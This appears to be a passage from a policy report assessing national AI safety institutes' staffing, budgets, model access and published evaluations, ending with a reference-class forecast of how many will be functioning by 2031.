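| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research, 11 | Control over deployment, 5 |
| Accountability | 27% | Rules for AI agents, about a third | Data, supply chains and open models, 5 |

Institutions are therefore 17 points ahead of technical evaluation. The gap between form and capacity also appears within the institutions category. Across its four indicators, 49 of 96 ratings (51 percent) are in the top two tiers. Countries reached those tiers in only 7 of 24 ratings (29 percent) for resources and implementation, compared with 42 of 72 (58 percent) for the other three indicators.

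Part of the difference comes from where the researchers set the thresholds. A country can reach the second tier for standards by adopting a national AI standard (even a copy of an international one), joining the relevant international committee, and having a certification scheme or a work plan. For adversarial testing, one route to the same tier requires published results of attacks on particular models, plus tests of whole systems or agents. A government can therefore do well on standards mostly through documents and memberships, which is much easier than doing the work needed to score well on testing.

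The ratings are a poor guide to any single institute. Tests by companies and universities count toward a country's technical rating, so a country with excellent laboratories could score well even if its institute did nothing. Reports published since January 2024 also count, so an institute that stopped publishing in the summer of 2026 would keep the credit for its earlier reports.

The sample includes 13 high-income countries but only three from the two lowest income groups, and the researchers chose countries partly by how much public information was available. That probably makes the averages look better than they would for the whole world. But researchers also answered "no" whenever they couldn't find proof that an arrangement existed, which makes the averages look worse.

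The organisations that produced the assessment also have interests in its subject. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference grew out of a conference series that the Chinese government started. Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writing group came from Chinese institutions, including Zeng's institute, which is the kind of body that the index counts. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, along with some foreign organisations, such as the British Standards Institution. The conference also recommends more international cooperation and offers to host it, so it has a reason to find gaps in cooperation.

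These interests are a good reason to be careful with China's ratings and with the recommendations. They seem less likely to explain why, across 24 countries, evaluation looks weaker than institutions.

### Britain's institute: more money, no statute

Britain's institute has the largest known budget and the longest list of published evaluations in the table. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the American center's $10 million budget at about an eighth of the British one, which implies a British budget of about $80 million a year. In October 2026 the British government promised its institute another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

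The new $80 million is about £60 million at the same exchange rate. It would triple the institute's annual budget if spent in one year, but raise it by two-thirds if spread over three.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government despite paying less than companies do, and with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 brought together evaluations of more than 30 systems. Several other national institutes use Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. Some of the smaller institutes' capacity therefore depends on Britain, which saves them money but would be a problem if Britain stopped maintaining the software.

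In September 2026 the UK government appointed Jade Leung vice-chair of the AI Security Institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute's two directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The next day he read parts of the letter to MPs and promised to publish it, so the institute can evidently get the prime minister's attention even though it has no formal powers. In the passage in Byrne's transcript, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the directors warn that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development.

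The British institute's legal position has hardly changed since 2023. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in British arrangements for AI safety. They include having no legal right to examine models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment. The committee praised the institute's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to a model before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether the model is safe. It recommended filling each gap, but the government doesn't have to follow the recommendations.

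Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should rely less on early access to models. It could, for example, help set requirements for the private firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure. They concede that this would need a political decision to widen its mandate, and warn against overstretching its technical staff.

### The American center: three names and no permanent director

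The Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By late October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

The center's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, although a department official described his appointment as temporary from the start (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the center still had none in November.

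In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. ABC News also cites two unnamed former officials who said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the center more influence and money.

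Britain's institute is also close to the head of its government, so closeness alone doesn't explain the critics' concern. But the British institute still publishes, so outsiders could notice if its conclusions changed under political pressure. The American center has stopped publishing, which leaves them much less evidence to judge it by.

The center's money hasn't fallen. Several people in government have in fact proposed much more:

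| Source of the figure | Amount per year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, fiscal year 2026 | Up to $10 million | In law |
| House bill, fiscal years 2027–2032 | $20 million | Passed in committee, June 2026 |
| President's request, fiscal year 2027 | $28 million | Request to Congress |
| Amendment to the House bill | $100 million | Withdrawn |

The president's request is the most surprising of these. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal 2026) shows that it would raise the center's funding from $11 million, slightly more than Congress's figure, to $28 million, while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million. Asking Congress to more than double the center's budget suggests that the administration is not trying to weaken it. The administration may want a capable testing body that reports to the government rather than the public.

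The House bill would give the center a founding statute and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million a year insufficient and offered an amendment proposing $100 million. He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed, and said the amount would be clearer once the bill was ready for the House floor. The bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate. It would only authorise spending, and Congress would have to provide the money separately. In November the center's budget was still $10 million a year.

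Some of its work continues through a company. On 28 October 2026 the data firm Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or dangerous purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject and that Scale tested about 30 models. The models answered about half the questions accurately, and usually answered even after identifying a question as potentially dangerous. The partnership began in February 2025, 20 months before it published this first benchmark.

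The center may also have better access to models than its published work suggests. The White House's September request to withhold models from the British institute was meant to give US agencies time for their own reviews, so at least some American officials were examining models before release. But the center may have done only part of that work.

### Germany's virtual beginning

Germany signed the Seoul statement in May 2024 but took just over two years to act on it. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI Safety and Security Institute, and the government formally announced it on 31 August.

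Germany's institute began as what the government calls a virtual institution, with a "nucleus" that draws on the Federal Office for Information Security for security and the Federal Network Agency for safety. A ministry spokesperson reportedly confirmed in early August that the nucleus was already working and had begun exchanges with its British and French counterparts. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) lists the questions the government has yet to settle, including the institute's scope, financial flexibility, location and permanent legal form.

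The institute's mandate has so far grown faster than the institute itself. The council's decision seems to have been mainly about the risks that advanced AI poses to cybersecurity. According to the later announcement, the institute will have more capacity and cover more subjects in a second phase, when it will also assess the opportunities of AI as well as its risks and pass findings to businesses and civil society.

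Both parts of the nucleus belong to agencies that regulate, although the institute itself is not supposed to regulate anyone. Interest groups want it clearly separated from regulators so that AI developers will trust it with their models. Pralle and colleagues highlight the option of making the institute a limited company owned by the federal government. That would separate it from its hosts and could give it more freedom over pay, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff.

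A virtual institute can still have real capacity. Germany's information security office has years of experience in testing software, and an institute that borrows ten of its specialists can start sooner than one that has to recruit ten. But borrowing takes specialists away from their existing jobs, so it adds to Germany's overall capacity only if the agencies replace them.

### Giving an existing body a new title

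In 2022 Singapore's government put S$50 million into a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which worked on problems such as how to share data without exposing it. In May 2024 the government designated the centre as the country's AI safety institute. The institute therefore had researchers on its first day, but its founding date doesn't show how much of their work changed.

France set up its institute, INESIA, without creating a new legal body. INESIA coordinates the national cybersecurity agency, a computing research institute, a measurement laboratory and a government unit that studies digital platforms. Japan put its institute inside an IT promotion agency, and South Korea put one inside a state electronics laboratory. India planned a central office that would work through universities and other partners. In China, an association of existing research bodies represents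 the country abroad, while the separate Beijing institute that Zeng heads does its own testing.

Founding dates and host headcounts are unreliable signs of capacity for institutes like these. A body that already had a hundred researchers still has them after it takes a new title, but the title may not have added any capacity. The number of people who test advanced models would be more informative, though these governments rarely publish it.

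The institutes' published work gives some reassurance about their expertise. For the network's 2026 meeting, Singapore's institute wrote about how to test a complete AI system rather than the model alone, for instance by building realistic test environments. The French institute wrote about how to evaluate when time, computing power or expertise is short. It recommends first asking whose decision a test will inform, then starting with light tests and going deeper only if they find something. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should disclose as much as they safely can while withholding details that would help someone misuse a model. Three short articles are a modest output, but writing them takes people who know something about evaluation.

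### Kenya and the counting of members

Of the network's members, Kenya has the least public evidence of an institute. The AI Security Institute's account of the 2026 meeting lists Kenya among the places whose institutes belong to the network, but it doesn't name a Kenyan institute. The World Internet Conference's index covers 24 countries, and Kenya isn't one of them.

Kenya has nevertheless taken part in the network's testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* lists it in all three joint exercises, including one that covered Kiswahili, a language in which few other members could judge a model's answers. A small team inside a ministry or university may do this work without a public budget or website. Such a team would be hard to distinguish from outside from a few officials who attend meetings.

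France and Australia, like Kenya, joined the network before they had an institute. France founded one about ten weeks after the first meeting, and Australia announced one after a year, so two of the three now have an institute at least in name. Membership may have helped their officials argue for founding one, although both governments could have been planning it anyway.

It is easy to count signatories of a statement as if each had set up an AI safety institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up organisations like the British one, and link to the government's announcement from the Seoul summit. The Seoul statement also had ten signatories besides Britain, but they included the European Union, which isn't a country, and Italy, which hasn't joined the network.

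### New names and joint guidance

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the United States first renamed its own. The network changed its name later that year. Britain's change was partly substantive, because ministers put more emphasis on crime and national security and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

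Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names within a few months of each other, but the institutes have fared differently since. The British one has been promised more money and has kept publishing, while the American one has lost two directors and said little publicly.

In July 2026 the network met in Seoul, alongside a major machine learning conference, as it completed its first best-practice document. The guidance is for outside organisations that evaluate AI models, and builds on an earlier NIST document. It has four parts:

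- how to define the purpose of an evaluation and choose suitable tests
- how to make results comparable, for example by controlling a model's settings and the scoring rules
- how to draw out a model's best performance, since a careless tester may conclude that it can't do something it can
- how to run the tests, keep logs and find errors

The third part matters a good deal for safety because two institutes may reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one gives it a single attempt at a hacking task and the other gives it a hundred attempts and better tools. Common methods would make such disagreements easier to explain.

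None of the four parts of the AI network's guidance sets a minimum for members' staff, money or independence, so a member could endorse the whole document without employing anyone able to follow it. Human rights institutions, by contrast, have the Paris Principles and a committee that can lower a member's grade. The AI network plans further guidance, particularly on testing AI agents.

### Label, growth or hollowing out

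Britain's institute is the clearest case of growth. It opened with real capacity, has kept its technical reputation and is due to receive more money. Its weakness is access, which depends on companies and, as September 2026 showed, on the White House. The EU's AI Office has grown in its legal powers. Its powers to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, but it is harder to tell from outside whether it has enough technical staff to use them well.

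The American center comes closest to hollowing out, but only partly. It has lost staff and directors and stopped publishing. But its budget has stayed flat, its access to models may have improved, and it never had powers over developers. I would call this a loss of openness and stable leadership rather than a general collapse. A permanent director and a few published evaluations would reverse much of it.

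Kenya's institute, if there is one, seems to exist mostly in name, although its part in the joint tests is evidence against that. Germany's and Australia's institutes are too new to judge. India's has a name and a plan, but results are harder to find. Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea have small institutes that do some work, but there is too little public information to tell whether they are growing.

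These descriptions could change within a year or two. The Philippine privacy commission went from no commissioners to roughly 95 staff in about a year. As of December 2026, seven of the twelve institutes with a founding date were about two years old or younger.

The absence of closures is weak evidence too. No government has yet abolished any of the ten institutes in Germany and the nine network members other than Kenya. Together these ten have existed for about 22 years. Suppose that each had a 13 percent chance of closing in any given year, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no closures in 22 years would then be

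$$0.87^{22} \approx 0.05$$

or about 5 percent, which is unlikely but not out of the question. At the same rate, only $0.87^{10} \approx 25$ percent of institutes would survive for ten years. The record so far is also what one would expect if governments almost never close them.

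## How well the comparison fits, and a forecast worked from it

Any estimate of how many AI safety institutes will ever do their work has to rely on the records of older agencies, so it depends on how similar the institutes are to those agencies.

### What the institutes share with older agencies

AI safety institutes were founded much as environment ministries were after the Stockholm conference. In both cases, many governments adopted a model praised at a summit before anyone could know whether it worked. The mandates are similarly loose.

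The institutes also have an international network, as privacy authorities and human rights institutions do. Shortly before its first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) wrote in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the network had no formal procedures for admitting members or making decisions. They saw it as a gathering rather than an organisation. They proposed votes for countries with an established institute, a lesser status for countries still getting started, and observer seats for companies and others. Tiers like these would have given governments a reason to hire staff. At present, a country with a team of three can apparently hold the same membership as a country with a team of a hundred.

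All this suggests that several institutes will appear to have little capacity in their fifth year. It is weaker evidence about whether they will grow, because growth depends on money, recruits and access, and the institutes differ from the older agencies in all three.

### Differences that help or hinder growth

Most AI safety institutes don't enforce any law, which probably makes them slightly less likely to grow. People who use a complaint-handling authority might defend it against cuts, but an institute that writes technical reports has few such users. On the other hand, it avoids the decade of court battles that most young competition agencies go through, and companies have less reason to lobby against it.

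Depending on companies for access is a bigger handicap. A government has little reason to pay thirty testers if they can only use the public version of a model, and good testers won't stay if that is all they can test. Companies also have reasons to limit the number of institutes they deal with. Adan and colleagues expected that only some institutes might get models to test, and that companies might be less willing to sign voluntary agreements if they knew the results would circulate more widely.

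Companies have recently offered access to private evaluators too. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that key AI companies have committed to give outside evaluators access to their operations. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for the same access that a company's own highly privileged employees have, public findings with only temporary redactions, and funding that continues after an unflattering result. If private evaluators get such terms, a finance minister may ask why the state needs its own testers. But an institute could demand the same terms, and a company that had granted them to a private group would find it awkward to refuse. It's hard to say which effect will be larger.

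The shortage of specialists makes growth less likely, because the pay gap between institutes and companies is even wider than the one privacy authorities face. A small institute may also depend on two or three specialists, so a single resignation can set it back a year.

Rapid change in AI both hinders and helps safety institutes. A test that separates safe from dangerous models this year may be useless next year, so an institute has to keep rebuilding its methods just to maintain its capacity. But each new model also gives politicians another reason to care, whereas attention to the environment faded after Stockholm and took years to return. The overall effect probably favours growth, since most weak agencies in the earlier cases lacked political interest more than they lacked up-to-date methods.

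A working institute also costs less because there are few leading developers to examine. A privacy authority is responsible for thousands of companies and public offices, while a team of thirty could follow a good part of what the leading AI developers release. Having so few developers weakens the case for many institutes, because the tenth team to test a model will usually learn little that the first nine missed. Adan and colleagues warned that an institute in every country might be wasteful duplication and mentioned regional institutes as an alternative.

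Medicines regulators have got around the same problem by using other regulators' work. In November 2025 Zambia's regulator approved lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV infection, after only 12 working days because it drew on the assessment of a regulator that the World Health Organization (WHO) trusts, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). A government could similarly staff an AI safety institute with five people who read British evaluations and advise ministers on them. That might be a sensible use of money, though the institute would rank as weak on any count of capacity, including the one below.

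Finally, the countries founding AI safety institutes are unusually rich. Seven of the ten institutes in the forecast below are in high-income countries, whereas the older agencies spread to nearly every country. This is the strongest reason to expect the institutes to grow more than the older agencies did on average.

### The reference class problem

Japan's institute is a technical body, a unit inside a state IT agency, a Japanese government office, and a new agency that followed an international summit. Each description puts it in a different set of past cases, with a different share of successes, and nothing about the institute shows which set to use. Statisticians and philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. That advice is little help here, because nobody has statistics on technical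 bodies in rich countries that test private companies' products without legal powers.

The four older agencies are weak precedents in one respect, because most of their work is legal or administrative. This report therefore checks them against three kinds of more technical body.

#### Science ministries

From the 1950s onward, governments around the world created ministries or councils to direct national science policy. Finnemore (1993), in *International organizations as teachers of norms*, asked whether they did so because they needed them. Her indicators of need did not match the pattern of adoption. UNESCO had taught governments that a modern state coordinates its science, and had promoted bodies to do it.

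Governments can therefore copy an agency for appearance's sake even when its subject is technical. Finnemore explains why science ministries spread but doesn't count how many later had competent staff, so the forecast can't use them to estimate that share.

#### Medicines regulators

Medicines regulators have the best capacity data of any agency considered here. WHO grades them on four levels. At level 1 a country has some elements of a regulatory system, at level 2 the system partly performs its essential functions, at level 3 it is stable and works well, and at level 4 it is advanced and keeps improving. Assessors score 268 items on matters such as inspections, laboratory tests and clinical trials (Khadem Broojerdi, Sillo and colleagues, 2020, *The World Health Organization Global Benchmarking Tool*). A regulator's overall level is that of its weakest function, so one that inspects factories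 well but can't track side effects gets a low grade.

To reach level 3, a regulator must fully meet all 60 items for the two lower levels and 90 percent of the 152 items for level 3. Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues found that 50 of 194 countries (26 percent) had reached level 3 or 4, while 99 were still at level 1. According to a 2022 WHO presentation, 50 countries were at level 3 or 4 in October 2018, 53 in November 2020 and 56 (29 percent) in April 2022.

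The number of countries at level 3 or above rose by only six in three and a half years. An average of 141 countries were below level 3 in that period, so the net yearly rate was (6 / 3.5) / 141 ≈ 1.2 percent. At that pace, a weak regulator has about a 6 percent chance of reaching level 3 within five years. These figures are rough, because only 88 countries had used the current scoring system by May 2022, and 58 of those had graded themselves. For countries that had not used it, WHO inferred a level from older assessments or from the regulator's established reputation.

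In WHO's African region, the number of countries at level 3 rose from two in 2018 to seven of 47 by mid-2025, according to the WHO Regional Committee for Africa's *Progress report on the implementation of the Regional strategy* (2025). The committee partly blames inadequate national funding for the slow progress and says joint assessments of medicines were irregular because they depended on donors. Ethiopia reached level 3 later that year, and Mozambique has followed, according to the EU-Africa Chamber's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*.

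A vaccine made in a country whose regulator WHO grades below level 3 can't get WHO's prequalification, which UN agencies and other large buyers rely on when choosing what to buy. A government with a vaccine factory therefore has a commercial reason to pay for inspectors. By contrast, no AI company currently loses customers because its home country's safety institute is weak.

#### Computer emergency response teams

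National computer emergency response teams handle serious cyberattacks, warn organisations about new threats and serve as a contact point for other countries. They are probably the closest match to AI safety institutes. They are small and technical, they compete with companies for staff, and many depend on information that private organisations choose to share.

The *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), counts 139 of 194 countries (72 percent) with a national team. The share was 89 percent among high-income countries and 46 percent among low-income ones. Coverage ranges from 96 percent in Europe to 43 percent in Oceania, according to *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025).

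These figures show where teams exist, and ITU warns that its index doesn't measure quality. By a stricter test, 98 countries reported belonging to FIRST, the worldwide association of response teams, or appearing on the list of TF-CSIRT, its European counterpart. If all 98 have a national team, they make up 71 percent of the countries that do. But Hountomey, Bahsi and colleagues report in *Cyber Incident Management in Low-Income Countries* that FIRST admits teams on the basis of set criteria and a site visit, whereas a team can get onto the European list by giving basic information about itself. In March 2021 the European scheme had 393 teams of all kinds, of which 177 were only listed, 184 were accredited and 32 were fully certified.

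Founding these teams resembles UNESCO's teaching, but ITU usefully assesses a country's readiness before it helps to build anything. According to a UK government guide, ITU had completed such assessments for 76 countries and had helped set up or improve teams in 14.

Some donor-built teams were actually used. The World Bank (2025) reports that it helped Ghana establish a national team and a cybersecurity authority between 2014 and 2023, and that people have used their contact point for reporting cybercrime more than 50,000 times. It also says the Bangladeshi government's team, which it financed from 2016 to 2020, played an important part in detecting and responding to attacks. The bank is describing its own projects, so these are probably among the better results.

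The teams' difficulties are similar to those of the AI institutes. Dominioni and Hinkel surveyed or interviewed twelve national teams and several international bodies in 2025. Without a formal arrangement, a national team relies on others to report incidents voluntarily, and they may keep quiet to protect their reputations. A team with close ties to the military can also lose the trust of the people it needs information from. For a weak set-up, Dominioni and Hinkel mainly recommend a law that strengthens the team's authority to request information.

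### What would count as functioning in 2031

A forecast needs a definition that someone could check. An institute counts here as functioning at the end of 2031 if it meets all four of these conditions:

- **Staff**: at least 20 full-time people who can build and run tests of advanced models
- **Money**: a budget of its own, committed for at least the following two years
- **Access**: more than public access to at least three leading models during 2031
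- **Published evaluations**: at least four in 2030 and 2031, with methods that others can check

The thresholds are assumptions. Requiring all four follows WHO's approach to medicines regulators, in which one weak function limits the overall grade. The staff threshold may be a poor measure of capacity by 2031, because AI agents could be doing much of the testing by then.

An institute that has never met at least four conditions counts as having stayed a label. That name is harsh for some of them, because the group will include small teams that do honest work. An institute counts as hollowed out if it has lost most of the staff, money or access it once had. A merger counts as abolition only if the testing team disappears.

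The forecast covers ten institutes: those of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, India and China. The institutes of Britain, the European Union and the United States are covered later because they started with more money, staff or powers.

### The forecast, step by step

**Base rates.** Each class gets a share $p_k$ of agencies that work properly and a weight $w_k$ for its resemblance to AI safety institutes. The combined base rate is the weighted average:

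$$p = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

| Class | Share working | Where the share comes from | Weight (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authorities | 45% | Estimate from the 2023 census, with a guess about silent members | 0.15 |
| Human rights institutions | 35% | Assumed; about half of the broadest count have an A grade, which measures independence more than capacity | 0.10 |
| Competition agencies | 45% | Assumed; the OECD's database covers little more than half | 0.15 |
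| Environment ministries | 30% | Assumed; no count exists | 0.10 |
| Medicines regulators | 29% | WHO grades, 2022 | 0.25 |
| Emergency response teams | 50% | Assumed; 71% is an upper guess based on memberships | 0.25 |

The technical bodies get half the total weight because their staffing problems are more like the institutes'. The result is

$$p = 0.15(45) + 0.10(35) + 0.15(45) + 0.10(30) + 0.25(29) + 0.25(50) \approx 40\%$$

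**Age.** Many of these agencies have had decades to grow, while the ten institutes will be about five to eight years old. The evidence on how quickly agencies develop is contradictory. Hountomey and colleagues cite guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency that allows a response team five years to reach an advanced stage: one year for the basics, then two for each of the next two stages. Competition agencies seem to need two decades, and medicines regulators take even longer. The forecast assumes that half of the eventual growth happens by 2031, which lowers its figure from 40 percent to 20 percent.

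**Differences.** Adjustments are easier to combine as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 20 percent chance is odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Each difference multiplies the odds, with a factor above 1 for those that favour growth:

| Difference from the older agencies | Factor (assumed) |
|---|---|
| Founders are mostly rich | 2.5 |
| No law to enforce | 0.9 |
| Access depends on companies | 0.6 |
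| Specialists are scarce and expensive | 0.7 |
| Technology changes within months | 1.3 |
| Few developers to examine | 1.2 |

Only the wealth factor is based on data. The odds that a high-income country has an emergency response team are 0.89 / 0.11 ≈ 8.1, compared with 2.5 for all countries, a ratio of about 3.2. The forecast uses a lower factor of 2.5 because three of the ten institutes are in poorer countries. It also assumes that wealth improves a body's odds of working about as much as its odds of existing.

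The factors multiply to 1.47, so the odds become 0.25 × 1.47 ≈ 0.37, and the chance is 0.37 / 1.37 ≈ 27 percent.

The base rates describe agencies that still exist, so the 27 percent chance of functioning applies only to institutes that last until 2031. The best figure on closures comes from the study of climate ministries reported by King's College London. Of the 38 countries that founded such a ministry, 8 no longer had one by 2021. Assuming those ministries had existed for ten years on average, the closure rate was about 2.3 percent a year, or 11 percent over five years. No institute has closed so far, which is compatible with that rate. The chance that an institute both survives and functions is therefore about 24 percent (0.89 × 27).

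An assumed further 7 percent lose their capacity without closing. This figure is low because most of these institutes have little capacity to lose. The rest remain institutes in name only.

| Outcome at the end of 2031 | Central estimate | Plausible range | Expected number of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functioning | 24% | 10–40% | 2 or 3 |
| Still a label, or too small to meet all four conditions | 58% | 40–75% | About 6 |
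| Abolished or hollowed out | 18% | 10–30% | About 2 |

The ranges are judgments, guided by the recalculations below. The expected numbers are also less certain than they look, because the ten outcomes aren't independent. If they were, the chance of none of the ten functioning would be $0.76^{10}$ ≈ 6 percent. But a frightening AI incident could lead many governments to hire testers in the same year, and a decision by the leading developers to deal only with private evaluators could hurt all ten at once. Very good and very bad totals are therefore both more likely than they would be if the outcomes were independent.

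The forecast for Britain and the EU depends on whether they keep their current capacity. Assuming each has a 5 percent chance a year of losing most of it, each has a 77 percent chance of avoiding such a loss over the next five years, and the chance that at least one of them suffers it is about 40 percent. The American center has the money and probably the access to meet the definition, but it would first have to start publishing again.

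### How much the assumptions matter

| Change to the calculation | Functioning in 2031 |
|---|---|
| None (central estimate) | 24% |
| The four older agencies only, weighted equally | 23% |
| Medicines regulators only | 18% |
| Emergency response teams only | 29% |
| Only a quarter of eventual growth by 2031 | 13% |
| Four-fifths of eventual growth by 2031 | 36% |
| Growth from a standing start, at the pace of medicines regulators | 8% |
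| No allowance for wealth | 11% |
| Access no worse than older agencies had | 34% |

The forecast ranges from 18 to 29 percent depending on the reference class, and from 8 to 36 percent depending on the assumptions about speed, wealth and access. The choice of precedents therefore matters less here than one might expect, given how much people usually argue about reference classes.

That is partly because the assumed shares happen to be close together. If only 10 percent of environment ministries and human rights institutions work properly, the figure for the four older agencies falls from 23 to 17 percent. Counting how many environment ministries work properly would improve the forecast more than refining the weights further.

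The ten also differ widely, so the average fits some of them poorly. For Kenya, the "no allowance for wealth" row is a better starting point than the central estimate. Germany has borrowed security specialists, so its figure should probably be higher than 24 percent.

### Early signs

Some events would justify revising the forecast for a particular institute well before 2031. Each factor below is an assumed multiplier on that institute's odds of functioning.

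| Sign | Reason to take it seriously | Factor (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own budget, fixed for several years | Brazil's inspectorate lost half its staff without any announced cut | 2 |
| A legal right to examine models before release | Response teams without such authority depend on voluntary reports | 1.7 |
| Outside reviews that affect something the government wants | Medicines regulators must reach level 3 before locally made vaccines can get WHO approval | 1.5 |
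| A founding statute | Makes closure slower, but a majority can repeal it, as in Mexico | 1.2 |
| Technical posts vacant for a year | Unfilled posts are an easy cut for a government to miss or deny | 0.5 |
| No published evaluation for a year | Outsiders can no longer tell whether the work continues | 0.5 |

An institute at the central estimate has a 24 percent chance, or odds of 0.24 / 0.76 ≈ 0.32. A budget fixed for several years would double the odds to 0.63, a 39 percent chance, while a year of vacant technical posts would lower the chance from 24 to 14 percent. Multiplying the factors when several good signs appear together would exaggerate the evidence. A government that passes a statute, fixes a budget and guarantees access in the same year has probably made one decision to take its institute seriously, and multiplying would count that decision three times.

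Two of the ten institutes already show one of these signs. South Korea's has a statutory basis, which is only weak evidence. Canada's has five years of funding, which will run out before the end of 2031, so whether it is renewed will be stronger evidence than the original promise.

Peer review would be the easiest of the good signs for the network to produce, since its members already run joint tests and could visit one another to see how each does its part. Response teams do this through FIRST. WHO goes further. International assessors examine a medicines regulator, and a new group of independent experts then checks whether the evidence supports the proposed grade. Reviews also need experienced assessors, and WHO's regulation department lost 35 experienced staff in 2025 after cuts in aid. The network has ten members, several of them barely staffed, so most of its assessors would have to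 come from the two or three strongest. If British testers found a partner's institute empty, it would be awkward for both governments, so the network might prefer to keep the results private. Private reviews might still help an institute improve, but they would put much less pressure on its government to fund it.
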